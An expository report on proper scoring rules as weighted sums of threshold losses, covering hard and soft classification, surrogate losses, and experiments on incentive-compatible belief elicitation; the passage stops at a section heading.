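# Proper scoring rules, piecewise linear losses, and the range from hard to soft classification

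## Hard labels, soft probabilities and the thresholds between them

Binary classification means predicting an outcome that has only two possible values from information available beforehand. For example, a doctor may want to predict whether a patient has a disease from age, blood pressure and test results. A hard classifier returns only the more likely class, while a soft classifier returns a probability for each class. Separate research communities worked on the two for a long time, but both can be described in terms of thresholds, which are probabilities at which the best action changes. Hard classification concerns a single threshold, soft classification concerns all of them, and a method can also target any number in between.

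If a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease, a doctor who must write down the likelier answer writes "no disease", and would write the same at 3% or 49%. A clinic that sorts its patients by risk needs more detail. *Large-Margin Classification with Multiple Decision Rules* (Kimes, Hayes and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of four risk groups with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. This patient belongs in the group between 25% and 50%, as does someone at 45%, and the clinic can sort them without knowing their exact probabilities. *Structured Machine Learning For 'Soft' Classification with Smoothing Spline ANOVA* (Wahba, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a physician who tells a patient how much lowering his cholesterol would reduce his risk of a heart attack. This requires the probabilities themselves, because a fall from 30% to 26% changes neither the label nor the risk group.

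### How two costs fix a threshold

The features x are everything on record about a case, and the conditional probability η(x) is the true probability that the outcome is positive given x. Two patients with the same features have the same η(x) but may have different outcomes. If η(x) = 0.3, about three in ten patients with features x have the disease. We cannot observe η(x) directly because the data contain only features and outcomes.

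Now suppose the doctor can treat or not treat. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive and costs c. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a false negative and costs 1−c. (Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so one may choose units in which they sum to one.) For a patient with conditional probability η:

- treating costs c if the patient is healthy and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is (1−η)c;
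- not treating costs 1−c if the patient is sick and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is η(1−c).

Treatment has a lower expected loss than no treatment when (1−η)c < η(1−c). Multiplying out gives c − ηc < η − ηc, and the ηc terms cancel, so the doctor should treat exactly when η > c.

Suppose that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so c is 0.2. For the patient at 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from treating and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from not treating, so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably healthy. If a missed case is only twice as bad, c rises to 1/3 and the doctor should hold off. *Classification, Penalized Likelihood, and the Support Vector Machine* (Wahba, 2004) gives the same rule in terms of odds, which is to act when η/(1−η) is larger than the false-positive loss divided by the false-negative loss.

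*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the more general case in which correct decisions also have costs and benefits. The threshold depends only on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one when the true outcome is negative and when it is positive. It equals the extra cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two extra costs, so the decision requires only one number derived from the table of four costs.

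In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the refusal annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 3.8%, but a $100 payment only if it is above about 15.5%. Because the threshold depends on the size of the payment, a classifier built for one fixed threshold would work badly for this bank.

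Hard classification means learning only whether η(x) lies above or below a single threshold. By default the threshold is 1/2, where both errors cost the same and the best action is to pick the more likely class. When the errors have unequal costs, the threshold is some other value c and the task is called cost-weighted classification. Soft classification means learning η(x) itself. An accurate estimate of η(x) works for every threshold, including those nobody had considered when fitting the model. A soft classifier can always be turned into a hard one by comparing its probability with c, and the result is called a plug-in classifier.

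### Scores, margins and surrogate losses

Most classifiers first compute a real-valued score f(x), then convert it into a probability, an interval or a label using a rule called the link. The simplest link uses the sign of the score, assigning positive scores to the positive class and negative scores to the negative class.

When the true label y is +1 or −1, the product y·f(x) is called the margin. It is positive if the score f(x) has the correct sign and negative if it has the wrong one, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero.

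A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given the outcome. Its average over the population is the expected loss, or risk. The obvious choice for hard classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the error rate. Cost-weighted classification instead uses the threshold loss, which is 1−c for a missed positive, c for a false alarm, and 0 for a correct decision.

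The whole population can't be observed, so in training one looks for a score function f with a small average loss on a sample, usually with an added penalty on complicated functions. This is very hard with the 0-1 loss because it is a step function of the margin. A small change to the parameters of f usually doesn't change how any training case is classified, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to tell which direction would be better. A slightly larger change may make the number of errors jump. Kimes and colleagues note that the minimisation is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works in every case.

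The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss, a tractable substitute for the loss of interest. Most surrogates are convex functions of the margin, and every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, point out that if the score is linear in its parameters, a convex surrogate makes the expected loss convex in those parameters, so the standard algorithms of convex optimisation apply. They also give a statistical reason for using surrogates. Some families of functions are so rich that minimising the 0-1 loss on a sample guarantees nothing about the error rate on new cases, but for some of these families, minimising a well-behaved surrogate does give a guarantee.

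Two surrogates will come up again and again. With z for the margin, they are:

- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), which one minimises in logistic regression;
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which one minimises in fitting a support vector machine, or SVM.

Logistic regression is the standard example of a soft method and the SVM the standard example of a hard one. They differ in their ideal score, the one that minimizes the expected loss. For the logistic loss, the ideal score is the log-odds, log(η/(1−η)), and the link 1/(1 + e^(−f)) recovers η from it. For the hinge loss, the statistician Yi Lin showed in 2002 that the ideal score is +1 whenever η is above 1/2 and −1 whenever it is below. The patient at 30% and another at 5% therefore have different ideal logistic scores, about −0.85 and −2.94, but the same ideal hinge score, −1, and no link can recover both probabilities from that one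 score.

Wahba illustrates this with 300 simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose true probability follows a sine wave between 0.1 and 0.9. A logistic fit with a smoothness penalty estimated the wave, while the SVM's score stayed close to +1 or −1, depending on whether the true probability was above or below 1/2. That is enough if one only wants the label. Wahba advises favouring the SVM when there are many features or the classes are nearly separable, and the logistic approach when the classes overlap substantially or the user wants a probability.

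### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" has two unrelated uses in this field.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability q happen a fraction q of the time. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a fairly weak requirement, since a forecaster who announces the long-run average every day also meets it. Many classifiers still fail to meet it. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, usually gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, even though it tends to rank cases correctly.

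"Classification-calibrated", by contrast, describes a loss. Bartlett and colleagues define it for a single case with conditional probability η and score α. If φ is the surrogate, the expected loss is ηφ(α) + (1−η)φ(−α), because the margin is α when the label is positive and −α when it is negative. The loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest expected loss over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest over all scores, so a score with the wrong sign can never minimize the expected loss.

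The exponential loss, e^(−z), is the surrogate behind the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. For the patient at 30%, the expected loss is 0.3e^(−α) + 0.7e^(α), which has a minimum of about 0.917 at α ≈ −0.42. Among scores of zero or more, the lowest expected loss is 1, at α = 0. Since 1 is greater than 0.917, the exponential loss passes the test at η = 0.3, and the same calculation shows that it passes at every other η except 1/2.

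Neither property implies the other. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but an SVM produces no probabilities whose calibration could be checked. The logistic loss is also classification-calibrated, but a logistic regression that leaves out something important can still give badly calibrated forecasts for new patients.

Some papers use the older name "Fisher consistency" for the condition on the loss, which can also cause confusion because the term has two versions. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) distinguishes them. The weaker version, Fisher consistency for classification, requires only that the ideal prediction fall on the correct side of 1/2, while the stronger, Fisher consistency for probability estimation, requires it to equal η. More generally, a surrogate and its link are consistent for a target loss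 if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the target risk to its minimum, so consistency always depends on the target loss.

### Two traditions

The statistical distinction between hard and soft classification goes back to a 2002 article by Grace Wahba. She and her colleagues had used the word "soft" since the early 1990s for problems where neither outcome is expected to be certain. *Statistical Learning in Medical Data Analysis* (Wahba, 2007) restates the distinction with two medical examples. In the first, a multiclass SVM uses gene activity to sort leukaemia patients into four types with almost no mistakes, so it is sensible to want a definite label. The second is the Western Electric Health Study, which followed 1,665 men for 19 years. Blood pressure and cholesterol at the start did not come close to separating the men who later died of heart disease from those who did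 not. People with high readings can live a long time, so the useful output is an estimate of each person's risk of dying from heart disease.

The losses are older than these names, and those for probabilities come largely from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had been arguing for over half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The paper proposed the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule, and its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. John McCarthy gave the first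 clear statement of this requirement in 1956. By the 1970s Leonard Savage and others had made proper scoring rules part of the theory of subjective probability, where they are used to elicit what a person really believes. Economists use them for the same purpose.

Margin losses come from machine learning, where the aim was a low error rate and the surrogate loss was a means to that end. Support vector machines and boosting made them popular in the 1990s. In 2006 Bartlett and colleagues wrote that such convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since returned, but they are still usually trained to classify with the logistic loss, which is a margin loss, or with its extension to several classes.

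Buja and colleagues argue that the machine learning and statistical traditions share much of their mathematics. In a sense their paper makes precise, the surrogate losses that machine learning uses only as a means to classify are the same losses that statisticians minimise when they want the probabilities themselves. On this view, most classifiers estimate a probability and then derive a label from it, and the SVM seems to be the only exception.

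People disagree about whether to estimate probabilities before applying thresholds. Elkan recommends this, at least for decision trees and Bayesian methods, with the probabilities estimated from the data as they stand and the threshold determined by the costs. Kimes and colleagues see a possible advantage in targeting the required thresholds directly, because this requires fewer assumptions about the shape of η(x) elsewhere.

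## Why a proper scoring rule is a sum of threshold decisions

Every proper scoring rule for probability estimates is a weighted sum of the losses for deciding at each threshold between 0 and 1. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight each threshold gets.

### Proper and strictly proper

Suppose a forecaster states the probability q for an event whose true probability is η. Let ℓ₁(q) be the loss if the event happens and ℓ₀(q) the loss if it does not. The expected loss is then ηℓ₁(q) + (1−η)ℓ₀(q). The scoring rule is proper if, for every η, the forecast q = η minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if, for every η, q = η is the only forecast that does so.

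One can usually check this by differentiating. The Brier score is (1−q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the slope of its expected loss in q is

−2η(1−q) + 2(1−η)q = 2(q−η).

This is negative when q is below η and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss has a single lowest point, at the truth. The log score is −log q if the event happens and −log(1−q) if it does not. (It is the logistic loss again, written in terms of the probability instead of the score f.) Its expected loss has the slope

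−η/q + (1−η)/(1−q) = (q−η)/[q(1−q)],

which changes sign at the same place. Both rules are strictly proper.

The absolute error |y−q|, with the outcome y coded 1 or 0, isn't proper. Its expected loss is η(1−q) + (1−η)q = η + (1−2η)q, a straight line in q. For the patient with a 30% chance of disease, the line is 0.3 + 0.4q, so an honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.3. If η is above 1/2, the line slopes downwards and the best forecast is 1. A forecaster therefore minimizes expected absolute error by giving the more likely class a probability of 1, and for this reason Buja and colleagues connect absolute error with the hinge loss of support vector machines. They also show that |y−q|^r is proper only when r = 2. With r = 3 the best forecast for this patient would be about 40%, and with r = 1.5 about 16%.

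The 0-1 loss is proper but not strictly proper. Every forecast below 1/2 gives this patient the same label and the same expected loss, 0.3, so forecasting the true probability does no better than forecasting any other value below 1/2. Forecasts that tie can still differ widely. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) use several formulas to combine two sources' reports of 0.3 and 0.8 about the same question, and get probabilities from 0.55 to 0.86. All of these are above 1/2, so they have the same 0-1 loss. If the answer turns out to be yes, the Brier loss is 0.2025 for a forecast of 0.55 and 0.0196 for 0.86.

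### The slope of the expected loss

The slopes for the Brier and log scores both equal q−η times a factor that depends only on q. This holds for every differentiable proper scoring rule, and the derivation in Buja and colleagues takes only a few lines. The slope of the expected loss is ηℓ₁′(q) + (1−η)ℓ₀′(q). If the rule is proper, this must be zero at q = η, whatever η is. Rearranging gives

−ℓ₁′(η)/(1−η) = ℓ₀′(η)/η.

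Let ω(η) stand for the common value of the two sides. Then ℓ₁′(q) = −(1−q)ω(q) and ℓ₀′(q) = qω(q), and putting these back into the slope gives

−η(1−q)ω(q) + (1−η)qω(q) = (q−η)ω(q).

The function ω cannot be negative anywhere, because a forecaster could then lower the expected loss by moving the forecast q away from the true probability η. Conversely, any non-negative ω gives a proper rule, because the expected loss then never rises as q approaches η from either side.

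Each half of a proper scoring rule therefore determines the other, apart from an added constant. Absolute error is not proper because its halves don't match. If we keep its loss of 1−q for an event that happens, then ω(q) must be 1/(1−q), and the loss for an event that does not happen must be −log(1−q) − q instead of q. The resulting rule is strictly proper. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, proves the general result without assuming that the losses are differentiable or even continuous. Any loss for an event that happens can be half of a proper scoring rule if it never increases with q and is finite for q strictly between 0 and 1.

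### Adding up the thresholds

To recover the losses themselves, we integrate their slopes. If a perfect forecast costs nothing and the integrals are finite, then

ℓ₁(q) = ∫_q^1 (1−t)ω(t) dt and ℓ₀(q) = ∫_0^q tω(t) dt.

Both integrals have a concrete meaning. Imagine that many people read the same forecast q, and that each has a different threshold t and acts if q is above it. If the event happens, the people who acted lose nothing. Those with thresholds of q or more did not act, and each of them bears the cost of a missed positive, 1−t. The integral for ℓ₁(q) adds up exactly these costs, counting people with threshold t in proportion to ω(t). If the event does not happen, the people with thresholds below q have raised a false alarm at a cost of t each, and the integral for ℓ₀(q) adds up those costs. Writing L_t(y, q) for the threshold loss at t, we can combine the two cases into one formula:

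ℓ(y, q) = ∫_0^1 L_t(y, q) ω(t) dt.

This is why ω is called the threshold weight. Buja and colleagues credit the formula to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), Savage (1971) and, in its most general form, Schervish (1989). The 1966 version covers smooth losses. To include losses that jump, such as the 0-1 loss, one lets ω put positive weight on a single threshold (a point mass). One also needs a convention for forecasts exactly equal to a threshold, but the choice hardly matters. According to Pruss, Schervish represented left-continuous rules by a single weighting of thresholds and all other proper rules by a countable sum of integrals.

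The formula also gives a proof of propriety without calculus. If the true probability is η, the best decision at any threshold t is to act exactly when η is above t, as in the doctor's choice of whether to treat. Forecasting q = η leads to this decision at every threshold. It therefore minimises every term of the sum, and so the sum itself, however the terms are weighted.

The same argument gives the extra expected loss from a wrong forecast. If q differs from η, the two lead to different actions only at thresholds between them. At each such threshold t, not acting has expected loss η(1−t) and acting has expected loss (1−η)t, so the wrong action adds |η−t|. The total extra loss is therefore the integral of |η−t|ω(t) over the thresholds between η and q. With a constant weight of 2, this is (q−η)². The integral is positive for every wrong forecast as long as ω puts some weight on every interval,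 however short, which is the general condition for a strictly proper rule. A rule with point masses at only a few thresholds doesn't meet this condition, because two forecasts with none of those thresholds between them have the same expected loss.

The threshold losses are also the simplest proper scoring rules. Adding two proper rules, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another proper rule. Every proper rule can be built this way from threshold losses, which cannot themselves be split into simpler rules.

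### A worked example and a table of weights

Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 and the event happens. The Brier loss is (1−0.7)² = 0.09. To recover it from thresholds, take ten of them, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and give each a weight of 0.2 so that the total is 2. A person who uses the forecast acts at the seven thresholds below 0.7, which costs nothing because the event happened. At 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 the person does not act, and the missed positives cost 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. These add up to 0.45, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.09. The integral gives the same number:

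∫_0.7^1 2(1−t) dt = (1−0.7)² = 0.09.

If the event had not happened, the false alarms at thresholds below 0.7 would have added up to 0.7² = 0.49. With the log weight, 1/[t(1−t)], the same forecast has a loss of −log 0.7, or about 0.36, if the event happens and −log 0.3, or about 1.20, if it does not.

The following table gives the weights of the most common rules.

| Loss | If the event happens | If it does not | Threshold weight ω(t) |
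|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | √((1−q)/q) | √(q/(1−q)) | 1/(2[t(1−t)]^(3/2)) |
| Log loss | −log q | −log(1−q) | 1/[t(1−t)] |
| Brier score | (1−q)² | q² | 2 |
| 0-1 loss | 1 if q ≤ 1/2 | 1 if q > 1/2 | point mass of 2 at 1/2 |
| Threshold loss at c | 1−c if q ≤ c | c if q > c | point mass of 1 at c |

Boosting loss is the exponential loss of AdaBoost, rewritten by Buja and colleagues as a loss on probabilities.

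Papers scale the weight ω differently. For the Brier score, Buja and colleagues list a weight of 1, as do Reid and Williamson (2018) in *Composite Binary Losses*, whose table shows that this gives half the squared error. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses 2, as the table in this report does, and uses the formula to estimate a classifier's score from one threshold query per case. Multiplying ω by a positive constant changes the size of the loss but not which forecast is best.

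Reid and Williamson also describe how to read the weight off a graph of the lowest achievable expected loss against η. For any proper rule the curve is concave, and ω(t) is minus its second derivative at t. For the Brier score the curve is η(1−η), whose second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the weight is uniform. For the threshold loss at c the curve is two straight lines that meet at η = c. Its slope changes only there, so all the weight is at c.

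### How the weights differ

The Brier score has the same weight at every threshold. The log loss has about 25 times as much weight at a threshold of 1% as at 50%, and boosting loss has about 127 times as much. The log loss and boosting loss both have infinite total weight near 0 and near 1, but the loss of any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is finite because the unweighted penalty is close to 0 for a false alarm at a threshold near 0 and for a missed positive at a threshold near 1.

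The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose a patient's true risk is 1% and a forecaster puts it at 0.1%. The extra expected Brier loss is 0.009², or 0.000081, the same as for any other error of 0.9 percentage points. The extra expected log loss is about 0.014, nearly 90 times what it would be for a forecast of 49.1% when the true risk is 50%. Whether this heavier penalty is desirable depends on the decisions people will make with the forecast. An insurer may care a lot whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%, while a doctor who treats only above 20% would not treat the patient in either case.

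Buja and colleagues regard the heavy weight on extreme thresholds as a drawback in many applications. They suspect that boosting works well despite its loss function because the models it fits are flexible enough to do well at all thresholds at once. They also see a reason not to put all the weight on one threshold, since people seldom know their costs exactly. If a hospital can only say that a missed case is between three and six times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold lies between 1/7 and 1/4, and it makes sense to spread the weight over that range.

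To make such choices easy, they introduce the Beta family of scoring rules, in which the weight is proportional to

t^(α−1) (1−t)^(β−1).

This is the formula for the Beta distribution, except that α and β may be zero or slightly negative. When α = β, the weight is symmetric about 1/2, and changing their shared value gives the standard rules. The value is −1/2 for boosting loss, 0 for log loss, and 1 for the Brier score. Above 1, the weight concentrates around 1/2. The share of the total weight between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 is 20% for the Brier score, about 30% at α = β = 2, and about 80% at α = β = 20. As α and β grow without limit, all the weight moves to 1/2 and the rule becomes the 0-1 loss, up to scale.

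Unequal values of α and β move the weight toward another threshold. If both are positive, the average threshold under the weighting is α/(α+β). For example, α = 2 and β = 8 give an average threshold of 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, while α = 20 and β = 80 give the same average with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Some statisticians fit models with weights concentrated in this way around the threshold they care about.

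The family therefore ranges continuously from soft to hard classification. Every member with finite α and β is strictly proper, so each would recover η(x) given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The members differ in which errors count most when the model can't match η(x) everywhere.

### Settling a belief at a random threshold

When researchers use a proper scoring rule to pay people for stating their beliefs, the rule rewards honesty only in people who maximise their expected earnings. Suppose a risk-averse person, whose utility is the square root of the payment, believes an event is 80% likely and is paid $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss. Their best report is about 74%, because moving towards 50% loses a little money if the event happens and gains much more if it doesn't.

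One solution is to draw a threshold at random and settle a single decision there. Hao and Houser (2011), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, describe a version that the economist Edi Karni published in 2009. It works as follows:

1. The person reports a probability q for the event.
2. The experimenter draws a number r, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.
3. If q is at least r, the person gets a bet that pays a prize if the event happens. If q is below r, the person gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability r.

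Suppose the person believes the event has a 30% chance but reports 50%. If r turns out to be 0.4, the person gets the bet, with a 30% chance of winning, instead of a lottery with a 40% chance. If r is 0.2 or 0.8, the false report makes no difference. A false report can therefore only lower the chance of winning, and it does so when r falls between the belief and the report. This is the same proof as the one from the threshold formula, with a random draw in place of the sum. Averaged over all draws, reporting q while believing p lowers the chance of winning by (q−p)²/2, which is the extra loss under a constant threshold weight of 1.

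The method is older than Karni's paper. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Smith seems to have invented it in 1961, and Ducharme and Donnell put it into practice in 1973. It is attractive because it assumes little about people's attitudes to risk. There are only two possible payments, so the person need only prefer a higher chance of the better one. Hao and Houser add that the person must have no other stake in the event, a condition that proper scoring rules also need. An uninsured farmer might reasonably overstate the chance of drought, because a prize paid in a drought would be worth more.

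Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, show that the same method works for any bounded proper scoring rule. The experimenter uses the score as the probability of winning a prize instead of paying it in money. With the Brier score, someone who reports q wins with probability 1−(1−q)² if the event happens and 1−q² if it does not. Economists call this the binarized scoring rule.

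Squared terms are awkward to explain to the public, and *Paired-Uniform Scoring*, by Wilson and Vespa, describes a method that avoids them. The experimenter draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the person wins if their report q is larger than at least one of the numbers, and if it doesn't, they win if q is smaller than at least one of them. The person therefore loses only if both numbers exceed q in the first case, which has probability (1−q)², or if both fall below q in the second, which has probability q². These are the same chances as under the binarized rule. If reports are in steps of about ten percentage points, two ten-sided dice can supply the random numbers.

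Using a chance of winning as the reward limits how strong the incentives can be. A probability of winning cannot change by more than 1, so neither ℓ₁(0) nor ℓ₀(1) can exceed 1. Adding the integrals for these two losses shows that the total threshold weight is at most 2. The binarized rule already reaches this limit, so a designer who wants a stronger incentive at some thresholds must accept a weaker one at others. The log loss can't be implemented this way because it has no upper bound.

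### Do people answer truthfully?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. The computer selected a red or a blue urn, and the participants had to state the probability that it was red. Before their first guess in each of ten rounds, they were told this probability, for example 3 in 10. Repeating the number gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize. All participants were told that an accurate report would maximise their chance of winning.

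One group of 60 participants also saw the exact chance of winning under each urn for every report they considered, and 41.5% of their reports were false. A second group of 60 did not see these chances, and 21.7% of their reports were false. In the first group, 15% of participants gave the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% in the second.

When the true chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, more than half of the reports in the group with full information were false, and 54% of these false reports lay between the truth and 50%. False reports in the group without the figures did not tend towards 50%.

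If red has an 80% chance, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. A participant may be tempted to give up that one percentage point overall for a 15-point better chance when the urn is blue. The one point is the Brier score's extra loss, (0.8−0.7)² = 0.01. Propriety guarantees that an honest report has the lowest expected loss, but not that the loss rises steeply as the report moves away from it. One participant explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

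Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the pull towards the centre, since there is only one prize, and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict it. Some people may have had trouble combining the two chances. When Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that did this for them, false reports fell to 32.5%. The drop was not statistically significant over all rounds, but the pull disappeared. Another group was given no figures and learned its chances of winning only from the feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the incentives themselves cause many of the errors. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards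 the centre.

Such errors can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which people add up numbers and then say how likely they are to have come first in a group of four. When participants saw no figures on the incentives, men rated their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When participants saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher who had run only the second version might have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

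Drawing a single random threshold doesn't seem to solve the problem. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, ran the same kind of comparison on that method and found that false reports became more common when participants learned the incentives, which Sun attributes to misunderstanding. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the incentive in Karni's version is even flatter. An error of ten percentage points lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with a full point under the binarized rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the wider literature in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

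None of this affects the use of proper scoring rules for training, where an algorithm minimises the average loss and does not hedge. People's reports seem to depend a good deal on how an experimenter presents the rule. In the 2022 study, another group of 60 read a description of the rule with two random draws but saw no figures for their chances of winning. They gave false reports 24.5% of the time, about as often as the group that knew nothing about the mechanism. Danz and colleagues doubt that these participants understood what the description implied, so the result may show only that the description did no harm.

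Another approach is to show people the threshold decisions. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends explaining the random-threshold method as a list of choices between two options. To report a belief, the person chooses in each row between a bet on the event and a lottery with a stated chance of winning, and the experimenter pays out the choice from one row picked at random.

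Hao and Houser went further and presented the thresholds one at a time. They told 130 students that a bag held ten chips, of which two or three were white, and that drawing a white chip paid $10 and a black one $1. A second bag held between one and nine white chips. Some students stated in advance how many white chips the second bag would need before they would switch to it. Others watched a number on a screen rise from 1 and pressed a key when they wanted to switch. The number stopped rising if it reached the actual count of white chips in the second bag before they pressed the key.

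Students reported more accurate beliefs with the clock. Part of the advantage comes from missing answers, because a student who waits too long often never gets to answer. If careless students choose a stopping point at random, Hao and Houser's formula implies that the clock keeps only half of their answers, but about 80% of the careful ones when the true chance is 0.2. With true chances above 1/2, this advantage would become a disadvantage. But students also chose the best strategy more often with the clock, where they only had to decide whether to switch at the number on the screen.

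## Moving from one threshold to all of them

Kimes and colleagues define a family of tasks between predicting a hard label, which places η(x) above or below one threshold, and estimating η(x) itself, which places it relative to every threshold. In each task, K thresholds, c₁ < c₂ < … < c_K, divide the range from 0 to 1 into K+1 intervals, and the learner predicts only which interval contains η(x). A single threshold at 1/2 gives hard classification, while thresholds at 25%, 50% and 75% give the clinic's four risk groups.

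### The target loss

Naming an interval amounts to making K decisions at once. If the learner names the interval from 0.2 to 0.4, then a person whose threshold is 0.2 should act, and people whose thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6 should not. Kimes and colleagues take the average of the K threshold losses and multiply it by 2:

ℓ(y, g) = (2/K) [L_{c₁}(y, g) + … + L_{c_K}(y, g)].

Here g is the named interval. Each term is the usual loss for the threshold c_k, where naming an interval above c_k counts as acting and naming one below it counts as not acting.

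To see why the right interval minimises the expected loss, compare two neighbouring intervals with c_k between them. Naming the upper one instead of the lower one changes a single decision, the one at c_k, from not acting to acting. The expected loss therefore changes by

(2/K) [(1−η)c_k − η(1−c_k)] = (2/K)(c_k − η).

Moving up past the threshold c_k lowers the expected loss if c_k is below η and raises it if c_k is above η. The expected loss therefore falls from the lowest interval to the one that contains η, and rises after that. The regret of choosing a wrong interval is 2/K times the sum of the distances from η to the thresholds between that interval and the one that contains η.

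For the patient with η = 0.3 and thresholds at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the factor 2/K is 2/3. If the learner predicts the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 and the patient is sick, the missed positives at 0.4 and 0.6 contribute 0.6 and 0.4, so the loss is 2/3 × (0.6 + 0.4), or about 0.67. If the patient is healthy, the false alarm at 0.2 contributes 0.2, so the loss is 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.13. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.13, or about 0.29. The following table shows the results of the same calculation for the other intervals.

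| Named interval | Loss if positive | Loss if negative | Expected loss at η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The two intervals next to the correct one have equal regret because 0.3 is equally far from 0.2 and 0.4. The top interval is on the wrong side of both 0.4 and 0.6, so its regret is (2/3)(0.1 + 0.3), or about 0.27. The worst possible report has a loss of 1.2 for a sick patient and 0.8 for a healthy one, because the average threshold is 0.4, below 1/2.

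Like the 0-1 loss, this loss is too hard to minimise directly, so Kimes and colleagues train with a convex surrogate.

### From one threshold to a continuum

The factor of 2 gives the familiar losses their usual scale. With the single threshold 1/2, each mistake has a loss of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the 0-1 loss. With a single threshold c, the target loss is twice the cost-weighted loss. With two thresholds, c and 1−c, the middle interval corresponds to declining to choose a class.

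At the other extreme, suppose the thresholds are evenly spaced and their number, K, grows. The learner names the interval that contains 2/3, and the outcome is positive. With thresholds at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, only the decision at 3/4 is wrong, so the loss is (2/K) × 0.25 = (2/3) × 0.25, or about 0.167. The loss falls to about 0.133 with nine thresholds and 0.113 with 99. Its limit is (1−2/3)², or about 0.111, which is the Brier score for a prediction of 2/3. In general, the sum over thresholds becomes an integral with a constant threshold weight of 2.

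Kimes and colleagues present this squared error as a target loss for soft classification, which they say had lacked one. Brier published the formula in 1950. Their contribution is to place it at the end of a sequence that starts with the 0-1 loss, so that hard and soft classification differ only in which thresholds are chosen.

Making the thresholds dense between 0 and 1 does not by itself determine the limiting score. Suppose half of the thresholds are evenly spaced below 0.1 and the other half evenly spaced above it. They still become dense as K grows, but in the limit the threshold weight is 10 below 0.1 and about 1.1 above. The result is a different strictly proper score, which penalises errors about rare events much more heavily than the Brier score does. Any spread of thresholds gives a proper score in the same way, with a weight equal to twice the density of the thresholds. The log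 loss cannot be obtained this way, because twice an average of threshold losses always has a total weight of 2, and the log loss has an infinite total weight. Thresholds evenly spaced in log-odds between two bounds give the log loss with its extreme thresholds cut off.

### What an interval leaves out

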